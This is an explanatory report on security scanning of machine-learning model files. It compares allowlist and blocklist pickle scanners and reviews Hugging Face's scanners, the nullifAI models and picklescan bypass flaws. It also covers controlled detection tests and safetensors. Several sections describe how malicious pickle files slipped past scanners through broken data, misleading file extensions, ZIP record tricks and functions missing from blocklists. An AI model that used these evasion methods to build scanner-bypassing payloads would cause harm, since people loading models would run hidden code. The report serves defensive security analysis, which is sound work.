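Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* explains why the company chose this method. A complete blocklist would have to include every dangerous function in practically every Python library, and nobody can compile one. By contrast, most popular models use the same few functions. Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the top Hugging Face repositories and allowed the functions it judged harmless. To qualify, a function must not:

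- run code or cause other code to run;
- read or change the attributes or items of an object;
- fetch other Python objects;
- start another round of deserialization.

The last three conditions guard against indirect attacks. A harmless-looking function may give an attacker access to a dangerous one, and a scanner that checks only the first function's name would miss the attack. Kellas and colleagues made one test model that used functions missing from scanners' blocklists and another that reached forbidden functions indirectly. Both got past two leading scanners.

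An allowlist avoids these problems only if every function on it is as harmless as its reviewers believe. The list also has to be extended when a harmless model uses a function that isn't on it. Fickling lets users add functions themselves, but its PyPI page warns them to make sure that an addition can't help an attacker run code. Users who are unsure can ask the Trail of Bits team to review it. Someone in a hurry to open a model might skip this check, and Fickling would then allow the function in malicious files too.

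### What each kind of list gets wrong

A blocklist passes any dangerous function its developers did not think to list. Fickling's general safety check also has this weakness because, unlike its allowlist for AI models, it relies on a list of dangerous modules. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-22609* reports that before version 0.1.7 this list omitted several modules that could run code, so malicious files that used them could pass. Trail of Bits fixed this by adding the modules, but such a fix covers only functions that someone has reported and protects only users who update.

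An allowlist has the opposite problem, in that it rejects harmless files. How often this happens depends heavily on what the list contains. Trail of Bits tested the AI model allowlist in its scanner, Fickling, on clean files from Hugging Face and on copies with malicious code inserted. Fickling caught all the malicious files and accepted 99% of the clean ones. But Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.6% of the harmless models it could scan.

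The two results seem to concern different checks. Qin and colleagues describe a default list that permits only a few of Python's built-in functions, such as `set` and `bool`, which doesn't match the list Trail of Bits built from AI models. Almost any PyTorch model would fail a check against the stricter default list because it needs functions from PyTorch itself. Trail of Bits' figure may be somewhat too favorable, since the company chose its test files from the same site it had used to compile its list.

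If a company imports 1,000 harmless models, a scanner that accepts 99% of them leaves ten to review by hand. At a false alarm rate of 99.6%, the company would have to review 996, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Blocklists cause false alarms too. The function `getattr` looks up part of an object by name, and an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. Many versions of YOLO, a popular family of models that find objects in images, have files that use the same function to rebuild the model. Qin and colleagues examined 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, most of them YOLO models, and judged them all harmless. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling flagged every one. A list of names could not have separated these files from malicious ones that use `getattr`, because the function's name is the same in both.

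A company can combine the methods by automatically loading files that use only functions on an allowlist, rejecting those with an obvious attack such as a call to `posix.system`, and sending the rest to someone who can read the program that Fickling decodes. The reviewer could also ask the model's publisher to explain any unusual functions or supply a safetensors copy.

### Where to scan

A public registry can scan each file when a publisher uploads it, as Hugging Face does. This protects users who would never run a scanner, but they depend on the registry's choice of tool and have to notice the warnings.

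Companies can scan again when they copy a model into a private registry, before anyone in the company opens the file and runs any malicious code in it. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, develops an open-source model registry called Bailo that includes two scanners by default. ClamAV searches for known viruses, and ModelScan searches for unsafe code in models.

Protect AI also recommends scanning the model after training, because an attacker who has compromised the training system could add code to a model that was clean at the start. It recommends another scan just before the company puts the model into service, in case someone has changed it in storage. An automated build system can run these scans and stop if one fails. Purser, a tool on PyPI, does this and can also stop Kubernetes from starting containers that use models with unapproved digests.

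A developer who downloads a model to experiment on a laptop may bypass all these controls. Running ModelScan first would help, but the developer has to remember to do it. Fickling's allowlist is more dependable because it automatically checks each pickle file as the program tries to load it. However, it works only in programs where it has been switched on, and this has to happen before any library that uses pickle starts.

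### Tying a scan result to a digest

A scan report stored as an ordinary text file is weak evidence. Someone could edit it, or replace the model after the scan and leave the old report next to it. A company can prevent both by turning the report into an attestation, using the same in-toto format that OMS uses for model signatures. The statement would need at least the following information:

| Part of the statement | What it would contain |
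|---|---|
| Subject | The model's name and SHA-256 digest |
| Type | A label that marks the statement as a scan result |
| Scanner | The program, its version and its settings |
| Result | The findings, with a list of any files the scanner skipped |
| Time | When the scan took place |

PyPI already publishes statements with this structure for software packages, although they record who released a package, not the result of a scan. The page for Promptfoo's *modelaudit*, another model scanner, shows one that lists the released file's name and digest, the statement type and the number of the matching entry in Sigstore's transparency log.

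Suppose a company scans a model, finds nothing dangerous and signs the result together with the file's digest. If an attacker later adds malicious code, the digest changes. The company's software then finds no signed scan result for the new digest and refuses to start the model. The company also doesn't need to rescan the file just to find out whether someone has changed it.

The digest has to cover everything that the company intends to approve. If the result identifies only one pickle file, an attacker can change the chat template or add a Python script without touching that file. The manifest's digest is enough for a container image, but a folder needs a list of every file's digest, as in an OMS signature.

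The company also has to decide whose scan results it accepts. An attacker who controls the training system could sign a clean scan report for a malicious model, so scanning, like signing, should run in a separate job with its own login identity.

A scan result can go out of date even if the model stays the same. Suppose Alice's company had used Fickling's general check before version 0.1.7 on a file whose attack used one of the missing modules. After the update, the signed result would still match the file's digest, but the new version would flag the file. The company's rule should also set a minimum scanner version or a maximum age for the result. After an important scanner update, the company should rescan its stored models and sign the new results.

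## Picklescan on Hugging Face: malicious models the scanner missed

Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories for its scanners to cover on 26 November 2026, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). The site scans pickle files mainly with picklescan, the open-source scanner on which Protect AI modelled ModelScan. In 2025, researchers repeatedly found malicious files that passed picklescan and ran their code when a user loaded them.

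### Five scanners and one label

Hugging Face once had an internal tool much like picklescan, but the company joined forces with the project and contributed to it. Like ModelScan, picklescan checks the functions that a pickle file would fetch, but it has a list of safe functions as well as a list of dangerous ones. It calls a function "suspicious" if it is on neither list. By late 2026, four other scanners also checked files on the site:

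| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| picklescan | Dangerous or unknown functions in pickle files |
| ClamAV | Known viruses and, in newer versions, dangerous code in common model formats |
| Guardian, from Protect AI | Anything in a model file that can run code, harmful or not |
| JFrog's scanner | Code in a model file that seems to have a malicious purpose |
| VirusTotal | Matches from many antivirus programs and other tools |

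Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* explains that Guardian reports any ability to run code because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. JFrog's scanner instead analyses the code it finds to reduce false alarms, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. Hugging Face's older documentation warns that ClamAV does not cover pickle attacks, but Cisco has since added detection to ClamAV for files such as `.pt` and `.pkl`.

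VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its scan results would appear on Hugging Face. Files sent to VirusTotal also become available to other people. After the July 2026 break-in, HiddenLayer's *Hugging Face Agent Intrusion Analysis* noted that Hugging Face had sent VirusTotal files from the repositories the analysis covered, and that paying subscribers could still read them.

A repository page shows scan results next to each file. For a pickle file, it also lists the functions the file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. If a scan finds an unsafe file, a message warns visitors to the repository. If a file has no badge, its scan may still be waiting or running, or may have failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*.

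Hugging Face combines the scanners' verdicts by showing the most severe one. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested how well this works. With the company's permission, they uploaded attacks on Keras and on Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. They also uploaded some harmless Keras files for comparison. These are four of the results:

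| Uploaded file | Guardian | JFrog | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras file with a harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras file with a malicious Lambda layer | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras file that exploits a loading flaw | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Skops file that exploits a loading flaw | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

Picklescan reported that none of the four files was a pickle, and ClamAV found no issue in any of them. Guardian and JFrog's scanner each caught a Keras attack that the other missed, so using both helped, but it also produced a false alarm about the harmless file. The Skops result is more worrying, because none of the scanners supported the format and Hugging Face still labelled the file "Safe". VirusTotal was not part of the test.

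Such labels matter because people rely on them. In a small survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 people who had shared or loaded models said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a site with built-in scanners.

### What happens to flagged files

Hugging Face advises the owner of a suspicious file to remove it. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, the company usually leaves flagged models online, and users can still download them at their own risk.

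Automatic blocking would also affect legitimate models. Qin and colleagues judged 21 models that Hugging Face labelled unsafe to be harmless, and one of them had about 600,000 downloads a month. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* likewise reports that the site labels some harmless models unsafe and that some malicious models carry no warning.

Protect AI's latest detailed totals show that, by 1 April 2025, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Guardian also reports harmless code, so not all of these issues are attacks. In October 2025, xcid and bquintero wrote in *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* that VirusTotal was scanning more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories.

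Qin and colleagues provide more recent figures for a smaller group. They looked up Hugging Face's labels for 10,125 files that might contain pickle data, all from their sample of new and popular repositories:

| Label | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 57.7% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 29.6% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 1,266 | 12.5% |

A user who avoided only the files marked "unsafe" would therefore have accepted more than a thousand files without a valid scan result.

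Developers also keep using models after a scanner has flagged them. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) took 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's public database in January 2026 and searched for their names in code on GitHub. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. One was a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads, which Protect AI had flagged because its pickle file could run code. Programs request these models by name, so developers may never see the warning on a model's page. None of the recurring usage patterns that Nguyen and colleagues identified included a check of where a model came from.

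### The two nullifAI models

On 20 January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not marked as unsafe. It published its findings in February under the name nullifAI. Both models contained code for a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker send commands.

PyTorch normally packs its files as ZIP archives, but these two models were 7z archives. ReversingLabs thinks this is probably why picklescan did not flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them in this format, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. Karlo Zanki, who analysed the models for ReversingLabs, thought they looked more like a test of a new method than an active attack, according to CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*.

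The pickle data inside the archives had another unusual feature. The malicious instructions came at the beginning, and the data became invalid shortly after them. To find out what such damage would do, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that wrote a line of text to the disk, and then a copy with an error near the end. Picklescan gave the expected warning about the intact file. Python and picklescan handled the damaged copy differently:

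| Stage | Python | picklescan at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that write the text | Carries them out | Checks that they are well formed |
| The error | Stops and reports it | Stops and reports it |
| Outcome | The text is already on the disk | No warning about a dangerous function |

Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it never reached the second step if the file was broken. Python runs each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it, without checking the file first, and an error near the end can't undo what the earlier instructions have done. In a real attack, the user would see the model fail to load and might delete it as a bad download, unaware that the malicious code had already run.

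Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours of the report and changed picklescan so that it could identify threats in broken files.

### Seven flaws with three causes

Two companies disclosed seven more flaws in picklescan during 2025. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* describes four, which the company made public in March after the maintainer had fixed them, the last in version 0.0.23. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes the other three. JFrog reported them on 29 June, the maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 on 2 September, and JFrog published the details on 2 December.

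| Cause | Sonatype, March 2025 | JFrog, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in file extensions | CVE-2025-1889 | CVE-2025-10155 |
| Stricter archive handling than PyTorch's | CVE-2025-1944, CVE-2025-1945 | CVE-2025-10156 |
| Incomplete lists of dangerous functions | CVE-2025-1716 | CVE-2025-10157 |

Picklescan used a file's extension to decide whether and how to inspect it, while PyTorch uses the contents. Picklescan could therefore miss a second pickle file inside a model archive if that file had an unusual extension. It could also treat a plain pickle file as a PyTorch archive, fail to open it and report an error instead of a threat. Digregorio and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a malicious pickle file the extension `.skops`. Picklescan reported that it was not a pickle file, but flagged the same file with a more familiar extension such as `.pkl` or `.pt`.

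The archive flaws arose because picklescan and PyTorch read ZIP files differently. A ZIP file records the name of each file inside it in two places, along with some technical settings and a checksum, a number used to detect accidental damage. Python's standard ZIP module, which picklescan used, cannot read an archive if some of these records are wrong. PyTorch's own ZIP reader is less strict. An attacker could therefore falsify a record so that picklescan could not inspect the archive but PyTorch would still load it.

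The remaining two flaws concerned picklescan's lists. One let a pickle file call Python's package installer, which could then fetch a malicious package. The other affected a module that picklescan already listed as dangerous. Because picklescan compared full names, it did not match functions from the module's submodules to that entry and rated them "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

In late 2024, Checkmarx's *Free Hugs* showed that both picklescan and ModelScan missed a function in Python's debugging tools. Picklescan's author quickly added the function to the list, and ModelScan's developers copied the fix. Checkmarx then found another way through, using the module that later appeared in JFrog's report, and the author added that module too. A few months later, JFrog got past the new entry through one of the module's submodules.

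More gaps followed in 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-225* (2026) describes a function that let a malicious file create empty files on the user's disk, which the maintainer fixed in version 1.0.1. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456* describes another gap, closed in version 1.0.4, and suggests treating every unknown function as dangerous or switching to an allowlist.

JFrog prefers a blocklist that a dedicated research team keeps up to date, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch off the protection. JFrog has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells a scanner backed by such a team, but false alarms are a real problem. In the study by Qin and colleagues, picklescan flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) even with its existing lists.

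### Reading a file as the loader reads it

Apart from the two flaws in the lists, all of these failures happened because Picklescan read files differently from the program that loaded them, so an attacker could put malicious code where only the loader would find it. JFrog concludes that a scanner must interpret files "precisely as PyTorch would". Otherwise, even a perfect list can't protect against code the scanner doesn't find. A scanner that does interpret files this way can still misjudge what it finds, as the gaps in the lists show.

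It is hard to make a scanner read a pickle file exactly as the loader does, because pickle has no official specification. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PickleFuzzer*, point out that Python comes with three programs for reading the format. Two of them load files, one written in Python and a faster one written in C. The third, pickletools, takes a file apart for inspection without loading it. Picklescan and ModelScan both rely on pickletools, while a user's computer normally loads the file with the C version.

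Applegate and Kellas built a tool that generates random pickle files, gives each one to all three programs, and compares the errors they report and the values they hold in memory at the end. It found 14 differences, four of them serious enough to let a malicious file past scanners like those on Hugging Face. Python's developers had released six fixes by the time the paper appeared, but this kind of testing can't prove that no differences remain. Registry operators also don't know which versions of Python and PyTorch each user will load a file with, so a scanner that interprets a file the same way as one user's software may interpret it differently from another's.

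JFrog recommends that companies immediately remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped the damaged file in ReversingLabs' experiment. It would also have covered at least three of the seven later flaws (CVE-2025-1944, CVE-2025-10155 and CVE-2025-10156), because picklescan reported an error in each case. It would not help when a scanner skips a file without reporting an error or approves a function that its lists should forbid.

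On a public registry, the rule would also block many legitimate models. Of the 1,266 files without a valid scan result in the table above, 580 did not need pickle, and Qin and colleagues counted nearly all the others as harmless. A registry could instead label such files "not scanned", so users would at least know that nobody had checked them.

### Quick fixes and shared mistakes

Picklescan's flaws did not stay open for long after researchers reported them. Sonatype thanked the maintainer for acting promptly, and the fixes for the three flaws JFrog reported took about nine weeks. JFrog then waited three months before publishing the details, which gave users time to update. Hugging Face also no longer depends on picklescan alone. Protect AI reports that Guardian was warning users about models affected by one serious Keras flaw before it became public.

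GitLab's advisory *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (August 2025) describes an error in reading pickle files that let malicious files past picklescan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online pickle scanners. GitLab rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. Picklescan's maintainer fixed it in version 0.0.27, but the advisory, which is filed under picklescan, lists no fixed version for ModelScan.

*The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes what appears to be the same error. Both scanners tried to work out which function a STACK_GLOBAL instruction would fetch, and both made the same wrong assumption about how a valid file is laid out. A file that broke the assumption crashed the scanners but loaded normally in Python.

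Two scanners are unlikely to make such a specific mistake independently. ModelScan drew on picklescan's design, and its developers had copied picklescan's fixes before. Copying spreads improvements quickly, but also errors. If two unrelated scanners each missed 10% of attacks, only about 1% of attacks would get past both, but close to 10% would if the scanners shared the code responsible for most of their misses.

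The scanners on Hugging Face therefore add less protection than their number suggests. Guardian grew out of ModelScan, and VirusTotal announced in October 2025 that it was adding support for both picklescan and ModelScan. The August advisory does not mention Guardian, JFrog's scanner or ClamAV, so it doesn't show that a malicious file would have passed every check on the site. Scanners with different designs can still make up for one another's mistakes, as they did with the Keras files. However, *ShadowPickle* (2026) describes further ways to evade model scanners.

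## How often pickle scanners fail in controlled tests

Researchers reported picklescan's flaws one at a time, so their reports don't show how often a scanner fails. Controlled tests measure this by running a scanner on files known to be malicious or harmless and counting the attacks it misses and the harmless files it flags. The results so far range from almost total failure to almost total success, largely because each team chose its files differently.

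### Where malicious code can hide

*The Art of Hide and Seek*, an August 2025 preprint, examines how a model file can reach Python's pickle loader and which functions a malicious pickle could then call.

To map the loading routes, the researchers started with the model formats listed in Protect AI's bug bounty programme. Using a code analysis tool, they found loading functions that eventually pass data to pickle in five libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NVIDIA's NeMo. They then read the code by hand and counted 22 routes. Some are common, such as a pickle file in a ZIP archive, while others involve older archive types, compression or several layers of packaging.

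The team tested picklescan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's online version of picklescan and Protect AI's online scanner. Every test file contained a direct call to the operating system, which each scanner should recognise if it reaches the pickle data. All four missed the call on 19 of the 22 routes. The researchers also found nine ways to make a scanner crash or stop early on a file that still loads normally, and seven of these worked against all four scanners.

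The researchers searched Python's standard library and three common packages for functions that pass their input to something dangerous, such as `eval`. An automated analysis narrowed the search to 447 candidates. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote test attacks for them, and a program ran each attack and returned any error messages so that the model could try again. This produced 104 working attacks, and the researchers found 29 more by hand. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of the 133 attacks, and the other scanners missed nearly all of them.

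These percentages don't estimate how many real attacks get through. The researchers were looking for functions missing from the scanners' blocklists, so high miss rates were almost guaranteed. They also tested no harmless files, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

### How vendors responded

Protect AI accepted some of the reports and updated its online scanner. The researchers had received $6,000 in rewards by the time of the preprint and $12,000 by August 2026, when they presented *The Art of Hide and Seek* at the USENIX Security conference.

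The libraries' developers responded in different ways. Keras closed one route in version 3.9.0, but the team behind TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models, considered a similar route an intended feature. NVIDIA closed one of two routes in NeMo and postponed a decision on the other for a year, saying it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

The blocklists improved little at first. *ShadowPickle* later tested 57 models that used dangerous functions from the study. Picklescan 0.0.32, released after the preprint, caught seven, and ModelScan caught none.

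### Three thousand altered models

For *ShadowPickle*, published in July 2026, researchers took 1,000 popular text-generation models from Hugging Face and made three malicious versions of each. They confirmed that every altered model still loaded and that its malicious code ran. The three kinds of attack require different things of the victim:

| Attack | What the model file calls | What the victim must do |
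|---|---|---|
| Installed package | A function in a public Python package that can run commands | Install the package and turn off weights-only loading |
| Extra file | A function in a Python file supplied with the model | Download the file and turn off weights-only loading |
| Replaced module | A normally harmless function in Python's standard library, which the attacker has altered | Install a package that replaces the original module |

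Weights-only loading, PyTorch's restricted way of reading pickle files, is on by default, but some legitimate models require users to turn it off. The researchers tested it alongside three static scanners and ModelTracer, which loads a model and watches what it does. They also ran all five tools on 3,000 other popular models that they presumed harmless:

| Tool | Installed package: caught of 1,000 | Extra file: caught of 1,000 | Replaced module: caught of 1,000 | Harmless models flagged of 3,000 |
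|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | 1,000 | 1,000 | 39 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 907 | 953 | 821 | 0 |

Picklescan and ModelScan missed every attack because none of the functions was on their blocklists. Picklescan's lack of false alarms is less impressive because the researchers had left out models that Hugging Face's scanners, including picklescan, had flagged. They also seem to have counted only its "dangerous" verdicts. On Hugging Face, picklescan marked examples of the first two attacks as "suspicious", and the replaced-module example passed all five of the site's scanners.

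Fickling caught every attack but accepted only 142 of the harmless models. It crashed on another 24, which the study counted as correct results. When the researchers added PyTorch's list of permitted functions to Fickling's allowlist, false alarms fell to 2,374, nearly all of them at a lower severity. But Fickling then missed all 1,000 replaced-module attacks, because the altered function's name was now on the allowlist. It caught them again with an added check that standard modules came from Python's own folders.

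Weights-only loading stopped 39 replaced-module attacks only because of where the malicious instructions sat in those files. After the researchers moved the instructions, it stopped none of the attacks.

The test was less varied than the large number of files suggests. For each kind of attack, the researchers prepared about 20 malicious pickles and inserted them into different models. A scanner that doesn't recognise a function will miss it in every file that uses it, so 1,000 misses may reflect only a few functions missing from its list.

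The attacks also depend on persuading the victim to do something first. Only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories had a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages to install, so a request to install packages might look odd for a language model. The replaced-module attack also gives the attacker little extra power. A malicious package can run code by itself, as the infected Mistral package did, so the attacker may not need the model at all. The installed-package attack is harder to detect because the package can be legitimate and only the model malicious.

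### Watching a model load

ModelTracer did best overall in the ShadowPickle test, catching 2,681 of the 3,000 malicious models with no false alarms. Casey and colleagues built it to record the Python functions that run while a model loads and the program's system calls, which are requests to the operating system. It looks mainly for calls that open network connections, start other programs or change file permissions. An attacker can't avoid detection just by choosing an unfamiliar function, because the resulting system calls are the same.

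ModelTracer misses attacks that use only the same system calls as normal loading, such as code that reads a private file and prints its contents. Malicious code can also stay inactive if it detects a test environment. In a small additional test, ModelTracer missed two of three models whose code first checked whether it was in a virtual machine, a simulated computer often used for analysing malware. Because ModelTracer has to load the model, users must run it on an isolated system.

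ModelTracer did much worse on an older research collection, missing 38 of 80 malicious models (47.5%) in tests by Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026). Eighteen of the 80 only printed a message, and the researchers judged three others harmless in normal use. Without these 21 models, ModelTracer missed 17 of 59 (28.8%).

Their own tool, RE-MOAT, compares a model's system calls with an allowlist of those that loading normally needs and reports any others. It caught all 59 models and flagged no harmless ones. But if the 21 excluded models count as malicious, it missed all of them.

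### Training a classifier to recognise malicious files

In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) used machine learning instead of a list of functions. They collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious pickle files from Hugging Face and calculated what percentage of each file's instructions were of each type, such as GLOBAL or REDUCE. They then trained classifiers on these percentages. The best one caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones.

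The paper reports an F1 score of 90% for this classifier, compared with at most 63% for existing scanners. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But the comparison is unfair because the scanners' scores cover only malicious files, while the classifier's score seems to average its results for malicious and harmless files. The published rates fit a test in which the classifier caught 14 of 16 malicious files and wrongly flagged 4 of 130 harmless ones. Its F1 score for detecting malicious files would then be 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 2 + 4), or about 82%, and averaging this with its score for recognising harmless files gives 90%.

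The researchers also tested the classifier on files outside its training data. On the older research collection, it caught 93% of malicious files but flagged 39% of harmless ones, while Picklescan caught 97% and flagged about 7%. The classifier also caught all nine files that the team had recreated from *The Art of Hide and Seek*, and all five in a small set of real malware that included the nullifAI models.

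The nine recreated files used unusual archives and compression, so they mainly tested whether the software could find the pickle data. The researchers did not test files in which an attacker had deliberately changed the mix of instructions. Such files could expose a serious weakness, because a few malicious instructions barely change the percentages in a file with thousands of harmless ones.

### Why the same scanner gets such different scores

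Picklescan's results show how much a score depends on the test:

| Test | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *ShadowPickle*, new attacks | 0% | 0% |
| *ShadowPickle*, functions from the 2025 study | 12% | Not tested |
| Qin and colleagues | 100% of those it could scan | 28.7% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, their own collection | 97.5% | 100% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, the older collection | 97.2% | 7.5% |

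Some of the variation comes from the version of Picklescan and how testers treat "suspicious" verdicts, but the choice of files also matters. For example, a collection full of YOLO models will produce many false alarms about `getattr`, while one that Hugging Face's scanners have already screened will produce few.

Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in the older collection. Digregorio and colleagues tested what appears to be the same version on nearly the same files, and it flagged only 16 of 254 (6.3%). Qin and colleagues measured a similar rate, 4.9%, on a larger collection, so Ohayon and colleagues probably made an error in running the scanner or reading its output.

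Qin and colleagues report the best result for a new scanner. Their tool, DITTO, follows the pickle instructions without running them and asks a language model whether the file's use of risky functions looks malicious. It caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. However, many of the test files came from the researchers' study of other scanners' weaknesses, which had guided DITTO's design. The results also depended heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

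### When almost every file is harmless

Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem for a registry, because malicious files are so rare. Weights-only loading stopped 68% of the malicious models in the ShadowPickle test and rejected 1.8% of the harmless ones. Suppose a registry used a scanner with these rates to check a million files, and that one file in 10,000 was malicious:

| | Malicious files | Harmless files |
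|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 68 | About 18,000 |
| Not flagged | 32 | About 981,900 |

About one alarm in 266 would be real. A person who spent ten minutes on each alarm would need about 3,000 hours to find the 68 malicious files, and the other 32 would remain online.

Two large searches suggest that the assumed figure of one in 10,000 is roughly right. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, found 91 malicious models among 705,991 on Hugging Face, or about 1.3 in 10,000. Digregorio and colleagues found 23 among 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025, or about 3 in 10,000. Both searches probably missed some malicious files, but even if the true figure were ten times the assumed one, the registry would have about 26 false alarms for every attack it caught.

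For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag no more than 68 of the 999,900 harmless files, a rate of about 0.007%. A test with 3,000 harmless files is too small to show a rate that low. ModelTracer flagged none of them, but its false alarm rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 per million files. RE-MOAT's results are stronger evidence, because all 23 of its alarms in the large search were correct. This suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.004%, at least for files that load without extra packages.

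At a false alarm rate of 1.8%, a company that imports 100 models a year would get only about two false alarms. Registries can save time by grouping alarms, since a reviewer may be able to explain the same warning in hundreds of similar models at once.

### What real attackers upload

Zhao and colleagues found the 91 malicious models with MalHug, a detection system they ran for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. MalHug decodes suspicious files and traces what the code does with its data, such as sending system information to a remote server. Seventy-six used pickle or a related format, and the other 15 used Keras.

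Most of the malicious code was crude. Apart from `getattr`, the functions that triggered the most warnings in pickle files were `exec`, `eval` and `system`, which are on practically every blocklist. MalHug flagged 3,775 uses of `getattr`, but the researchers found no attacks among them. One account had uploaded ten models that gave a remote computer control of the victim's machine. They carried the label "for research use", but their connections to outside servers worked. Some of the other models were harmless demonstrations by security researchers.

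Existing scanners caught most of the 85 real malicious files that the ShadowPickle team tested from the MalHug collection. ModelScan and picklescan, which missed all 3,000 of the team's own attacks, each caught 84. Fickling caught all 85, and ModelTracer caught 63.

This success is partly circular, because MalHug uses Fickling and ModelScan to select files for closer inspection. An attack that both tools missed would probably not have entered the collection. Digregorio and colleagues avoided this problem by searching for unusual behaviour. The 23 malicious models they found also ran system commands or gave an attacker remote control. But they excluded 10,815 files that needed additional packages, so they would have missed anything like ShadowPickle's installed-package attack. Neither search can show how common sophisticated attacks are.

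A scanner that catches only crude attacks is still useful, since many attackers copy published code. More careful attackers can download picklescan and ModelScan and change a file until neither flags it. The nullifAI models may have come from someone experimenting this way. Language models also make it easier to find functions missing from a blocklist. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 2025, and much stronger models are now available.

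## Safetensors and restricted loading: removing the code instead of searching for it

Scanners miss dangerous functions that aren't on their lists. Developers can avoid this problem by storing weights in a format that can't call functions, such as safetensors. If a model is available only as a pickle file, they can use a restricted loader, which permits only a few functions.

### What a safetensors file contains

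Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for the format's main library, describes three parts:

1. The first 8 bytes hold one number, the length of the header.
2. The header is a table in JSON, a common text format. It lists the name, number type, shape and position of each tensor.
3. The rest of the file consists of the tensors' numbers.

Here is the header of a tiny invented model with two tensors. F16 means that each number takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes.

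| Tensor | Type | Shape | Bytes needed | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `scale` | F16 | 2 × 3 | 6 × 2 = 12 | 0 | 12 |
| `bias` | F16 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 12 | 18 |

To load `bias`, a program goes to byte 12 of the data, reads up to byte 18 and treats the result as three numbers. The format has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions, so an attacker can't use the file to make the program call a function. A tensor named `posix.system` would load as an ordinary array. The header can also hold free-form notes, but only as plain text.

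The tensors must fill the data section exactly, with no gaps, overlaps or leftover bytes. In the example, the library would reject a file with 20 bytes of data, or one in which `bias` started at byte 14. This rule leaves no room to hide a second file between or after the tensors. It also means loading the tensors should never take more memory than the size of the file. The library limits the header to 100 MB so that an attacker can't overwhelm a program with an enormous table.

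Developers also like safetensors because it is fast. A program can read the header and then load only the tensors it needs, which helps when a model is spread over several GPUs. Hugging Face reports that the language model BLOOM loaded on eight GPUs in 45 seconds with safetensors, down from 10 minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

A safetensors file doesn't include the code that defines the model's architecture, so the user needs to get that code from somewhere else. The format doesn't protect against a malicious loading script supplied with the weights.

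### What the auditors found

The format's safety depends on the programs that read it. In March 2023, the research group EleutherAI, working with Hugging Face and Stability AI, hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library, and two consultants spent a week on it. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none rated high severity. According to the sponsors' summary, EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the auditors found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code.

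One of the audit's more important findings was that the library did not, at the time, check whether the tensors reached the end of the file. An attacker could therefore append a complete Keras model to a safetensors model, and some programs would load the safetensors model and others the Keras model. To demonstrate the problem, the auditors made the PDF of their report double as a ZIP archive, which contains four of these combined files.

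Signing would not help against this trick, because a double file has only one digest and its signature is valid whichever model a program loads. A scanner that treated the file as safetensors might not look at the Keras part. Hugging Face changed the library to reject any file with extra data at the end.

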